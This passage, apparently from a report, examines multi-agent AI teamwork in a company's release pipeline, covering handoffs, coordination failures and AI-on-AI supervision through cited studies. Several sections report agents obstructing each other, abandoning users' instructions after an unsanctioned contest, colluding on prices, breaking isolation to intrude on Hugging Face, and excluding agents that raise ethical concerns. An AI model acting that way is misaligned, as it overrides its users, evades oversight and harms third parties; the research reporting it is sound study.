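Before Kotalwar and colleagues, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues had also found that a team can do worse than one of its members. It pooled the results of many studies and found that combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, as Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) report in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* Combinations were more likely to help when people could judge when to rely on the AI.

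Comparing a person and an agent working together with the better of the two working alone sets a high standard, and it leaves out the time people save. In the release function, the approving engineer can stop at most 16 of the 20 faulty changes by herself, but only 12 when the reviewing agent chooses which cases she reviews. The company might still reasonably prefer the combination, because it takes 2.5 hours of her week instead of 40.

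Later results are mixed. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025) cites studies from that year in which AI teammates improved team performance and learners' achievement. The simulated archaeology teams did worse than the agent alone in some arrangements and slightly better in others. The 2024 average also comes from older AI systems, and as AI improves, it will more often outperform the people it works with. A company should therefore compare its own team of people and AI with the people alone and the agent alone, and repeat the comparison when it changes the agent.

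### The objection to "teammate"

Some researchers object to calling AI a teammate at all. In *Can AI Make the Team*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni says that calling AI a partner anthropomorphises it and that it is better to treat it as a powerful tool. Other critics, whom Choudhuri and colleagues cite, argue that such language hides the human labour behind AI and gives machines credit that belongs to people.

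*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to the early 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as something like a colleague and Douglas Engelbart imagined it as a means of extending human intellect.

The National Academies committee defends calling an AI system a team member on narrower grounds. The system qualifies if it takes on a role and its work is interdependent with other members' work. It doesn't have to resemble a person, and the committee thinks that teams of humans and animals may be a better comparison. Being a team member also doesn't give the system any authority, because who controls whom is a separate choice.

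This definition is reasonable, but people may read more into the word than the committee intends. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about human co-workers or AI and found disagreement over whether AI should take initiative or own outcomes. *What's in a Name?* (2026) compared the labels "teammate", "support" and "tool". People who already saw their AI as a teammate accepted it more readily, but presenting it as a teammate could reduce some kinds of acceptance, after controlling for how much of a mind people thought it had. The company can avoid the problem by using the name "release agent" and stating what the agent does and who answers for it.

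The word "team" also causes problems in research because it covers very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) classified 54 experiments from 53 papers on "human-AI teams". The largest group contains 18 experiments in which one AI assists one person, typically by recommending an answer before the person decides. This is usually level 4 on the ten-level scale.

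Common definitions of human-AI teaming require the AI to act as a teammate and the members to have unique abilities. Hughes and Habli conclude that if these requirements matter, 25 of the experiments (46%) don't count as human-AI teaming. In 18 of them, the AI is arguably just a tool, and in the other 7, the humans and the AI do the same job.

Team size matters even more for an organisation. Most of the experiments Hughes and Habli found had one human and one AI. Some had several humans or several AIs, but none had several of both, as the company's release function does. Hughes and Habli searched only for the phrase "human-AI team", so they may have missed research under other names, such as "human-autonomy team".

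### What an agent should report

Whatever the company calls its agents, people need to know what they are doing. The National Academies recommend research on how to keep people aware of an AI system's goals, assignments, progress and next actions, as well as its confidence, its ability to do the task and the validity of its data. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* sorts the information that a team has to share into three kinds, which concern the task, the agent and the teamwork. For the payment change, the release agent might report:

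| About | Report | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Since 16:40, the shop has rounded each item's price in the second currency | Product manager, on-call engineers |
| The agent | No person has read this change, and the tests relied on the lead agent's plan | Approving engineer, on-call engineers |
| The teamwork | Two more payment changes will go out tonight unless an on-call engineer pauses them | On-call engineers |

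The release agent should send these without waiting for a question, since the on-call engineer can't ask about a change she has never heard of. It also needs some awareness of the people. If it knows that the approving engineer already has 30 changes waiting, it can hold back a non-urgent request or send it to someone else.

Reporting every change to everyone would take too much of the team's time. If five people each spent 30 seconds on a report about every one of the week's 1,000 changes, they would use almost 42 hours between them, compared with 100 minutes if each received only the 40 reports that mattered for their job. Somebody would have to decide which 40 each person received, and check now and then whether people had missed anything they needed.

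People also need to be able to tell when a report is wrong. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI decision support and describes a "fluency trap" that often raises people's trust without improving their decisions. In the last drone experiment, the pilot misreported where it was flying. The on-call engineer should therefore be able to check directly on the servers which version of the code is running, and compare the charges on a few recent orders with what customers should have paid.

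## Information lost at handoffs

A handoff is the transfer of work, and of responsibility for it, from one person, team or system to another. A low-risk change in the release function goes through six handoffs. It passes from the product manager to the lead agent, then to a coding agent, the testing agent, the reviewing agent, the release agent and finally the on-call engineer.

Whoever takes over needs to know five things:

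| What to carry | Example from the payment change | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State | Rounding is live, and two more payment changes are waiting | The note is out of date before anyone reads it |
| History | The first version failed a test, so a coding agent rewrote it | The sender passes on only the final version |
| Intent | Customers should pay a whole-unit total | The sender describes the step and omits its purpose |
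| Open doubts | Nobody has checked a sample order with finance | "Not checked" turns into "no known problems" |
| Responsibility | The night shift now decides whether to reverse the change | Each side thinks the other is still in charge |

Hospitals in Pennsylvania reported 1,565 handoff-related events for 2014 and 2015, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory. In about 20% of the reports, nobody had given a handoff, and in another 16%, the handoff omitted details of the patient's condition. These percentages cover only reported problems, so they don't show how often handoffs fail.

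### How control rooms change shifts

In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) compared shift changes in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, a US railway dispatch centre and a Toronto ambulance dispatch centre. They searched notes from more than 400 hours of earlier observation for 21 handoff strategies and found 19 in at least one setting.

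The handoffs took 1 to 15 minutes and were always face to face, with the incoming person free to ask questions. People usually also looked at the displays and recent log entries, so the conversation didn't have to cover everything. The outgoing person stayed responsible until the update was over. The incoming person then took the seat or the audio line, which showed everyone who was in charge. One ambulance dispatcher said that plugging in your headphones too early was "almost insulting".

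Mission control put the most effort into its handoffs. The two shifts overlapped by an hour, and the outgoing controllers explained their positions on possible changes of plan. For example, one controller wanted a leaking power unit switched off during re-entry and explained why, so the next controller could defend the decision if somebody reopened it. A log entry reading "unit off for re-entry" would have recorded the unit's planned state without the reason for it.

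A handoff can also remove errors, because the person arriving sees the situation fresh. In 16 shuttle handoffs, the incoming staff asked 75 questions, and 8 of them were attempts to catch a mistake, such as "Do you know that for sure?"

The two strategies that Patterson and colleagues never saw were read-back, in which the receiver repeats the message so that the sender can correct it, and going through the information in the same order every time. But the observers had collected their notes for other purposes and could have missed things, and no one tested whether the 19 strategies work. The study is useful mainly as a good source of ideas from people whose failures can have serious consequences.

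### The arithmetic of a chain

Information theory sets a limit on what a chain of summaries can carry. Let X be what the product manager wants, Y the request she writes, and Z the plan that the lead agent writes from it. If the lead agent learns about X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, or how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data processing inequality holds however capable the lead agent is, and applies again at every later step.

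Suppose the product manager is equally likely to want the order total rounded or each item rounded, and would write "round to whole units at checkout" in both cases. Then I(X; Y) = 0, and the plan will be right half the time. If four shops in five round the total, an agent that knows this can guess right 80% of the time, but it can't improve on that by rewording her sentence.

The inequality doesn't specify how fast information disappears. In a simple model, each handoff loses a share *e* of the intent that reaches it. After *k* handoffs, (1 − *e*)^*k* of the intent is left, so

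loss = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*

The release function has six handoffs, so with an invented *e* of 3%, the loss is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 16.7%. The loss would be 5.9% if *e* were 1% and 46.9% if *e* were 10%.

The model assumes that what one handoff drops is independent of what the others drop. If every handoff drops the same 3%, perhaps because no form has a space for reasons, nothing more is lost after the first handoff and the total stays at 3%. If each drops a different 3% of the original, the total is 18%. The loss in a real chain could be even higher, since someone who has misread the request may throw out correct details that no longer seem to fit.

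Read-back reduces *e*. If it repairs 80% of the losses at each handoff, *e* falls to 0.6% and the loss after six handoffs falls to about 3.5%. But each read-back compares a message only with the one before it. If the testing agent reads the plan back to the lead agent, the lead agent will confirm that the shop should round each item, because it wrote that in the plan.

Access to the original request helps more, because the reader can then learn about X without relying on the chain, and the inequality for the chain no longer limits what the reader can know. In the simple model, a reviewing agent that works from the original request loses only 3%. The on-call engineer, two handoffs later, loses 8.7% (1 − 0.97³), or 3% if she reads the request herself. In the rounding case, though, the written request was ambiguous, so the reader would also have to ask the product manager.

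### Two permits on Piper Alpha

The simple model also gives every detail equal weight, but a single missing fact can be enough to cause a disaster. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarizes the public inquiry's findings.

Two jobs were open on one of the platform's pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid. One work permit covered a repair to the pump. The other covered its pressure relief valve, which a crew had removed for testing and replaced with a loosely fitted cover. The crew hadn't finished by the end of the shift, so their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room, but didn't tell the operations staff the status of the work. At the shift change, people discussed the pump but not the valve. Neither the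 control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve, and the two permits did not refer to each other.

At about 21:45, the other condensate pump stopped. Macleod and Richardson (2018) explain in *Piper Alpha* that the operators knew the first pump was out of service for a repair that had not yet begun, so it was reasonable to start it. The missing valve would have been hard to discover because it belonged about 15 metres from the pump and one floor up, and the safety office filed suspended permits by trade rather than by location. The inquiry concluded that the most likely cause of the first explosion was a leak of about 30 kilograms of condensate through the cover. Most of the physical evidence was on the sea bed, so the inquiry reconstructed the cause largely from witness accounts.

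The written procedure would probably have prevented the mistake. It required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the site and sign off permits together. But as Macleod and Richardson point out, the operators were busy with their own shift change then, and maintenance staff got used to leaving the permits behind. The scale of the disaster owed a lot to fire pumps that nobody could reach and to pipelines from other platforms that fed the fire, which the handoff doesn't explain.

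The release function could fail in a similar way. Suppose one coding agent changes the rounding and another changes the invoices to match, each under its own ticket. A night-shift engineer who reverses the first change has no reason to look for the second. She would see both if the company listed open work by the part of the shop it affects rather than by the agent doing it.

### A trial in nine hospitals

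Better handoffs can probably reduce errors. The best evidence here is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a before-and-after trial of I-PASS, a programme for trainee doctors on children's wards. I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. Its standard format and its synthesis step, which is a form of read-back, resemble the two strategies that Patterson and colleagues never saw in control rooms.

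Each hospital recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year. The trial covered 10,740 admissions:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm from preventable errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The last row shows harm that involves no error, which serves as a check because better handoffs shouldn't affect it. It changed only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. Handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient after the programme compared with 2.4 before it.

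The trial had no control group. The nurses collecting the data knew which period they were in, though the doctors who classified the incidents did not. Written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. The programme also included workshops, coaching and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from read-back.

### What agents pass to one another

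Agents hand over work through prompts, summaries, files and shared databases. A prompt contains only what the sender puts in it. Files last longer, but finished code rarely shows which alternatives the coding agent rejected, or why. A database entry such as "tests passed" is easy to look up but doesn't show whether the tests relied on a mistaken plan.

An early attempt to count such failures was Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Their taxonomy, known as MAST, came from seven software frameworks for running several agents together. They sorted the failures in 1,642 records of agents at work into 14 types, in three categories:

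| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| System design | About 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% |
| Checking the result | About 24% |

Losing the conversation history made up only 2.8% of failures, and withholding information 0.85%. These figures may understate how often information is lost, because an agent that never received the rounding rule can look just like one that disobeyed its instructions, and disobeying instructions is a separate type of failure in MAST. The figures also describe the models and frameworks in use at the time.

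*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) revises the MAST list of failure types for agents that each keep a private record of their work. Some failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, no longer arise. Others get worse, including failing to ask for clarification and distorting the scope of a task.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured how often one detail was lost between two agents. A lead agent had a coding agent build software whose output needed a field with a particular name. The coding agent received only the task description and context that the lead agent wrote, and each request started a new conversation, although the files remained. With Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the lead agent had the name but failed to pass it on in 4 of 18 builds per model (22%). This failure was more common with weaker models. Builds with the failure averaged 0.18 for compliance, against 0.44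 for the rest, though the weaker models may account for part of that gap.

A loss of 22% in one handoff is far above the invented 3%, but it concerns a single detail in a single benchmark. One possible reason for such omissions is that an agent works from wrong assumptions about what another agent knows, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls deficient theory of mind.

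The loss can also be close to zero. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) had models relay messages along a chain and told them to preserve the content. Strong models showed no telephone-game effect. With weak models, the format of the message made a large difference, and no format corrected mistakes. Once the researchers had successfully inserted an error into the third message, it was still in the sixth in 83% to 100% of chains. A company that saves money by using small models to relay messages may therefore be raising *e*.

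### Summaries of summaries

Copying a known fact is easier than handing over something the sender is still working out. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) introduces 56 small text games, each with hidden rules that fit into 300 characters. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next.

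All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from remembering its history was lost when agents passed on notes, and after eight rounds the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

Liu then changed one thing at a time. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, the loss disappeared, so changing agents was not itself the cause. In another version, the players still received only a 300-character note, but its writer could read the complete record. This recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. For GPT-6.1 Sol, notes of the same length now contained 47% of the facts about a game, up from 24%. Most of the loss therefore came from summarising summaries. Telling the writers to record their evidence, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open,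 made little difference.

This strongly supports going back to the original, though it doesn't test the formula directly because each agent also learned something new by playing. Suppose three engineers on successive night shifts each handle one complaint about a wrong total and write "one complaint, refunded". A fourth engineer who reads only the latest note sees a minor incident. If she reads all three complaints, she may notice that they all involved orders with several items, which suggests the rounding is the cause. The company could have its agents write each handoff note from the full log and the original request, which takes more computing but no more of anyone's time.

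### When a requirement turns into a remark

A handoff note can include a detail but word it so weakly that the recipient doesn't act on it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in which a necessary approval was missing. A reviewing agent correctly identified the problem, but the handoff note described the approval as, for example, a formality to complete later, and the next agent went ahead without it.

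The researchers took 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged in this way, and ran each through two setups. The next agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. They then added an instruction to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it and a safe alternative to each note, and the agent no longer chose any forbidden actions. Telling the agent to check its authorisation, without repairing the note, also cut the rate to 1.6%. So a good result doesn't prove that the handoff was sound, and the next reader of the same note may not make that check.

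Sun and colleagues chose conditions likely to weaken the notes, such as pressure to fit an existing plan, and the receiving agent's standing policy was that a caveat alone need not stop it, so the 85.2% is not an estimate for everyday work. A related comparison is more useful because it points to a remedy. Adding only the instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%. "Do not publish until finance has confirmed the sample order" is therefore a much safer note than "finance confirmation outstanding".

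### Between a person and an agent

People often reveal their doubts without meaning to. If the day engineer hesitates before saying that the payment change is fine, the night engineer will probably ask why. An agent's summary can be as fluent where the agent guessed as where it checked. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecast by agents working in sequence, in which the later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. That is one case, and the readers in Sun and colleagues' experiments were also agents, so neither shows how often such handoff notes mislead people. Still, it would be sensible for every note to list separately what nobody has checked.

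When people hand work to agents, they leave out what any colleague would know. Someone from finance might have understood the product manager's request, and a new employee who found it unclear could have asked at lunch. The lead agent had only one sentence and went straight to a plan. Read-back would help, but only if the agent expresses the request in a different form, such as the sample order, instead of repeating it word for word.

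An agent's log remains available at any hour after a handoff, which is a clear advantage over the control rooms, where the outgoing person was usually out of reach. Asking the agent to explain an earlier decision is less reliable than reading its log. If the agent starts a new conversation each time, as the coding agent in *AppSci-Bench* did, it can consult only the files, and its explanation may be a plausible guess.

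Responsibility is harder to hand over than information. *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices*, which analyses a survey of hospital staff, treats the handoffs of information, responsibility and accountability as separate. When the release agent posts "payment change live" at the end of the day, it passes on information, but no one has taken over responsibility for the change. The company could keep the day engineer responsible until a named colleague accepts the change, which would also make it easier to trace who was responsible if something went wrong.

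Engineers can't talk through every change at the end of a shift, so they would have to pick the ones with unresolved doubts. But they would rely on the agents' notes to find those changes, and doubts are among the details that get lost in notes, so they should also discuss a few changes chosen at random.

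## How groups of agents perform when their work is interdependent

Agents can depend on each other while both are still working, not just when one hands work to the other, as with the rounding and invoice changes that clashed. When tasks are linked in this way, groups of capable agents have often done much worse than a single agent given the same work. The company therefore can't reliably predict a group's performance from its members' levels of automation or from how well each does alone. Testing agents one at a time is a reasonable shortcut when their tasks have little to do with each other.

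### Three kinds of interdependence

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James D. Thompson distinguished three ways in which parts of an organisation can depend on each other:

- **Pooled.** Each part contributes separately to a common result, as when two coding agents fix unrelated bugs.
- **Sequential.** One part's output is the next part's input, as when a coding agent passes a change to the testing agent.
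- **Reciprocal.** Each part's output feeds back into the other's work, as with the rounding code and the invoice code.

*The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020) explains that coordinating pooled work takes only common rules, while reciprocal work needs people to keep adjusting to one another. Thompson expected organisations to put reciprocally dependent jobs in the same group first, according to *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019). For the company, that would mean giving the rounding and the invoices to one coding agent.

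Thompson's kinds are only an ordering, like levels of automation. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, repeat an earlier question that the ordering can't answer, which is whether three pooled links amount to more or less than one reciprocal link. They propose a measure of how much one unit depends on another:

dependence = (F² + B²) / (R² + F² + B²)

R is the part of a unit's outcome that it controls itself, F is the part the other unit controls, and B is the part that depends on how well their actions match. If an on-call engineer's shift depends mostly on what the release agent publishes (F = 3), a little on her own repairs (R = 1), and not at all on matching (B = 0), her dependence is 9/10. The release agent's dependence on her may be close to zero, and no level of automation would show this difference. However, someone has to estimate F, B and R, and Victor and Blackburn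 calculate the measure for only two units at a time.

*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) gives a yes-or-no test for whether agents can do a task correctly without coordinating. They can if the task is monotonic, meaning that new information never invalidates a conclusion that was valid before, and if any steps that depend on each other happen in order. Searching for bugs is monotonic because finding a second bug doesn't make the first one disappear. Dividing a budget is not monotonic, because one agent's spending can make another's plan impossible.

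Ju ran ten tasks on three models. In the uncoordinated version, each agent saw only its own part, and software simply joined the outputs. The four pooled tasks produced valid results in 90% to 100% of runs, and the two sequential tasks did so in 60% to 100%. The four tasks that involved sharing a limited resource failed in every run. This is not very surprising, since agents that can't see each other's claims on a budget would stay within it only by luck.

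Coordination made the runs 2.3 to 4.4 times as expensive. If a share *f* of tasks needs it and it multiplies the cost by *c*, a company that coordinates everything wastes this share of its spending:

waste = (1 − *f*)(*c* − 1) / *c*

With *f* = 0.1 and *c* = 2.3, the waste is 51%. This is a good reason to sort the work first, but the sorting can be wrong. When Ju reclassified ten business workflows under different but reasonable assumptions, three changed category. The rounding and invoice changes would probably have looked like pooled work until customers complained.

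### Proofs and bug searches

Mathematical proof suits large groups because once someone proves a statement, it stays proved. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of its Claude agents. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a graph of the theorem statements and their dependencies, so any agent could see which pieces were ready to work on. The early attempts seem to have failed because the agents lost track of the project, not because they had too little or too much autonomy.

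Two months later, a much larger team repeated the proof without that platform. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes one lead agent and 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work:

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Human direction | Occasional | None during the run |
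| Output tokens (pieces of text written) | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of proof | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

This is strong evidence that a very large group can work well on the right problem. It doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because the November team had a newer model and started with 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed and 47 results from the first proof. Lean, the language the agents wrote in, also checks every step, so a helper couldn't pass on a faulty proof. The release function has no such check, and its tests didn't catch the rounding mistake.

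Searching for security flaws also divides well among agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports on 45 agents that shared a forum while they searched 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code. But the group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the parts assigned to the separate agents. Within those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so an organisation might benefit from using both.

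### Agents sharing a codebase

Software is harder to divide because a change in one file can break another, but agents can still build it together. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The team had an exact target because the compiler had to build the Linux operating system, which it did.

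Anthropic set a looser target when it told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. With 10 agents there are 45 pairs whose work might clash, and with 80 there are 3,160. The results depended heavily on the model:

- **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** got a much smaller share of their proposed changes into the shared code as the groups grew. At 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 proposals and closed few of them.
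- **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** got most of their changes in, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files.
- **Sonnet 5** got most of its changes in and also worked on shared files.

All the games were bad, whichever model built them. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. So the share of accepted changes measures how well agents avoid collisions, which they can do without building anything worth having. For example, an agent that never opens the invoice file can't collide with the agent that owns it, but the shop may still overcharge customers.

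*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. In each task, the two agents each add a different feature to the same open-source program. The features are compatible, but they usually touch the same code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent adding both features.

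Up to a fifth of the agents' actions were messages. These reduced conflicts between edits but didn't significantly improve success. In one failed task, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values the code should use. The company's two coding agents could make the same mistake if they divided up the files without overlap but never discussed how to round numbers.

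Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent acted as if its partner's announced work didn't exist. In 32%, agents broke promises or made promises nobody could check. The remaining 26% were failures of communication itself, such as unanswered questions.

On a set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each agent succeeded independently, the two-agent rate would imply a rate of √0.686, or 83%, for each. Three agents would then all succeed 57% of the time, and four 47%. The actual rates are well below that, so the agents probably interfered with each other, although 46 tasks is a small sample.

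### One agent for each user

The agents in *CooperBench* have compatible goals, but people in a company often give their agents competing requests. Raveendran and colleagues call this goal interdependence and distinguish it from dependence between tasks.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each user a separate agent and compared the team with one agent that served everybody. Their 77 scenarios cover four settings. Researchers share a computing budget, programmers share a queue for getting changes in before a release, patients share a clinic's calendar, and groups of people share a food order, restaurant reservation or trip booking. These are the scores for two models in three of the settings, as a percentage of the best possible result. The teams could exchange messages:

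| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Release queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

In both arrangements for the computing budget, users state their needs at the start and agents do the rest. The level of automation is the same, but the single agent scores more than twice as high as the team. A team of Opus 5 agents also scores slightly lower than a single Sonnet 5 agent (30 against 32), so a company could lose the benefit of a better model by organising its agents badly.

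The causes differed between settings. In the computing-budget teams, many agents never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the food orders and bookings, the special request nearly always went to the agent that completed the purchase, but that agent often committed before the message reached its working context. At the clinic, where some patients' details arrived over several calls, the acting agent had everything it needed in 57% of the cases that Opus 5 missed, so more messages wouldn't have helped those patients. Opus 5 teams at the clinic did better when they couldn't message each other and had only the shared notes and calendar.

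Paliskara and colleagues found remedies, but each suited a particular setting. The release-queue teams reached 97% when every agent knew the order of priority and a lead announced which change to drop. Clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic team to 95%, above the single agent. For shared purchases, appointing a lead to check out worked no better than a plain rerun. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the runs that Opus 5 had previously failed, compared with 46% for a rerun.

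A single agent for everybody isn't always available, and it might not suit the release function if the product manager and the on-call engineers want different things. The release queue is the closest match, and its remedy takes little effort. Somebody with authority sets the order in which changes go out and says which one will wait.

### Separate facts and identical habits

Groups can also fail because the information they need is split between members. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), two agents each hold half of the numbers for one calculation. Without shared memory, neither could find the final answer, however good it was at arithmetic.

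In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual members. Groups of most models chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of 400 discussions, and groups of Mythos 5 in about 85%. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the groups' failures came mostly from how they shared and weighed what they knew.

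Telling agents to trust each other more would not be a safe fix. In another Anthropic experiment, one of four sources gave false reports, and a listening agent had to notice that these reports contradicted the other three sources. Agents need to judge whether a lone colleague has an important fact or is wrong.

Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 of them started a game project together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a test with a queue of limited capacity, agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Nearly all the work stopped because the whole group checked the queue very often, whereas one agent doing so would have been a nuisance. The same tendency matters when one agent reviews another's code.

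Anthropic then gave three agents incompatible instructions. Each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and obstructed them in turn. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end within four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents held a performance contest and the losers gave up their users' instructions. This is much better than fighting, but the users never agreed to the contest. If the product manager and an on-call engineer gave the company's agents conflicting orders, the agents should ask the two of them to decide.

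Agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. When Anthropic had agents compete as sellers, those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated with one another, although they were meant to be isolated, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Paliskara and colleagues count this incident among the serious harms from multi-agent systems.

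### Better business results, worse ethics

A group of agents can do a job better than a single agent and still be worse in other ways. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting proposals based on cases where US regulators had penalised a company, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

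With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics, which for the proposals meant following the principles Anthropic had published for its models. The difference arose partly because single agents refused the work more often. Excluding refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from groups also rated the groups' proposals less ethical.

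Dividing the work seems to have caused much of this. An agent with a narrow job, such as financial projections, rarely considered whether the whole plan was acceptable. A coding agent in the release function could write its part of a pricing scheme flawlessly, though it would have questioned the scheme if it had seen the whole. Others ignored the agents that did raise concerns and stopped including them in emails.

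The finding doesn't hold for every model. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly vanished in the consulting tasks (from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1) and the sepsis task, but stayed the same for news recommendations. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no comparable gap, but neither result is very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the group's working procedures.

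### Whether newer models will solve the problem

There is good evidence that agents are getting better at working together. Sonnet 5 shared files where earlier models couldn't, and Mythos 5 did far better than its predecessors in hidden-profile discussions and conflicts. *CooperBench* tested models that are now old, so its finding that pairs succeed only half as often as one agent may not hold for today's models.

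But progress has been uneven. Mythos Preview was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 but still avoided shared files instead of learning to work on them. In the clinic scenarios where details arrived over several calls, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 93%, while a team of them scored 57%. The team also scored 93% when all the details came in one call. A company that tested the agent alone, or only on cases with all the details in one call, would have expected the team to do well.

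The simulated settings could make teams look worse than they would in real workplaces. Researchers built many of the scenarios to create conflict, and usually ran every agent on the same model. Real users would also talk to each other. If two programmers both needed the last place in the release queue, one might ask the other to wait. But people can't correct a clash they don't know about, and a group of agents can do a great deal before anyone looks.

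Differences in results can also be due to chance, which is a particular problem for claims that a new way of coordinating agents improves performance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two designs for sharing information between agents against a baseline with no coordination, and couldn't detect any effect with the number of runs it had. The company would face the same problem if it tested whether one coding agent or two should handle linked changes. Suppose one agent succeeds half the time and two succeed a quarter of the time. With 20 runs of each, that difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, which could be luck, but with 100 runs of each it is about 3.8.

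## AI systems that check and direct other AI systems

People can't watch everything a group of agents does, so companies also use agents to assign and check the work. This often makes sense, because agents are fast and can look at every change. But AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, so a second machine check adds less protection than one would expect from its miss rate alone. A level of automation doesn't account for these shared mistakes, and it may not even show whether the approver is a person.

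### Three arrangements

The release function already contains three common ways for one agent to supervise another:

| Arrangement | Example | What a level records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead agent assigns work | The lead agent gives tasks to coding agents | Nothing on the ten-level scale, which needs a human | Whether the lead agent checks the work or only reads reports |
| One agent works and another verifies | The reviewing agent passes or blocks a coding agent's change | Nothing, for the same reason | Whether the two make the same mistakes |
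| A monitor passes cases to a person | The reviewing agent sends 50 changes to the engineer | Level 5 for those 50 | Faults in the other 950 |

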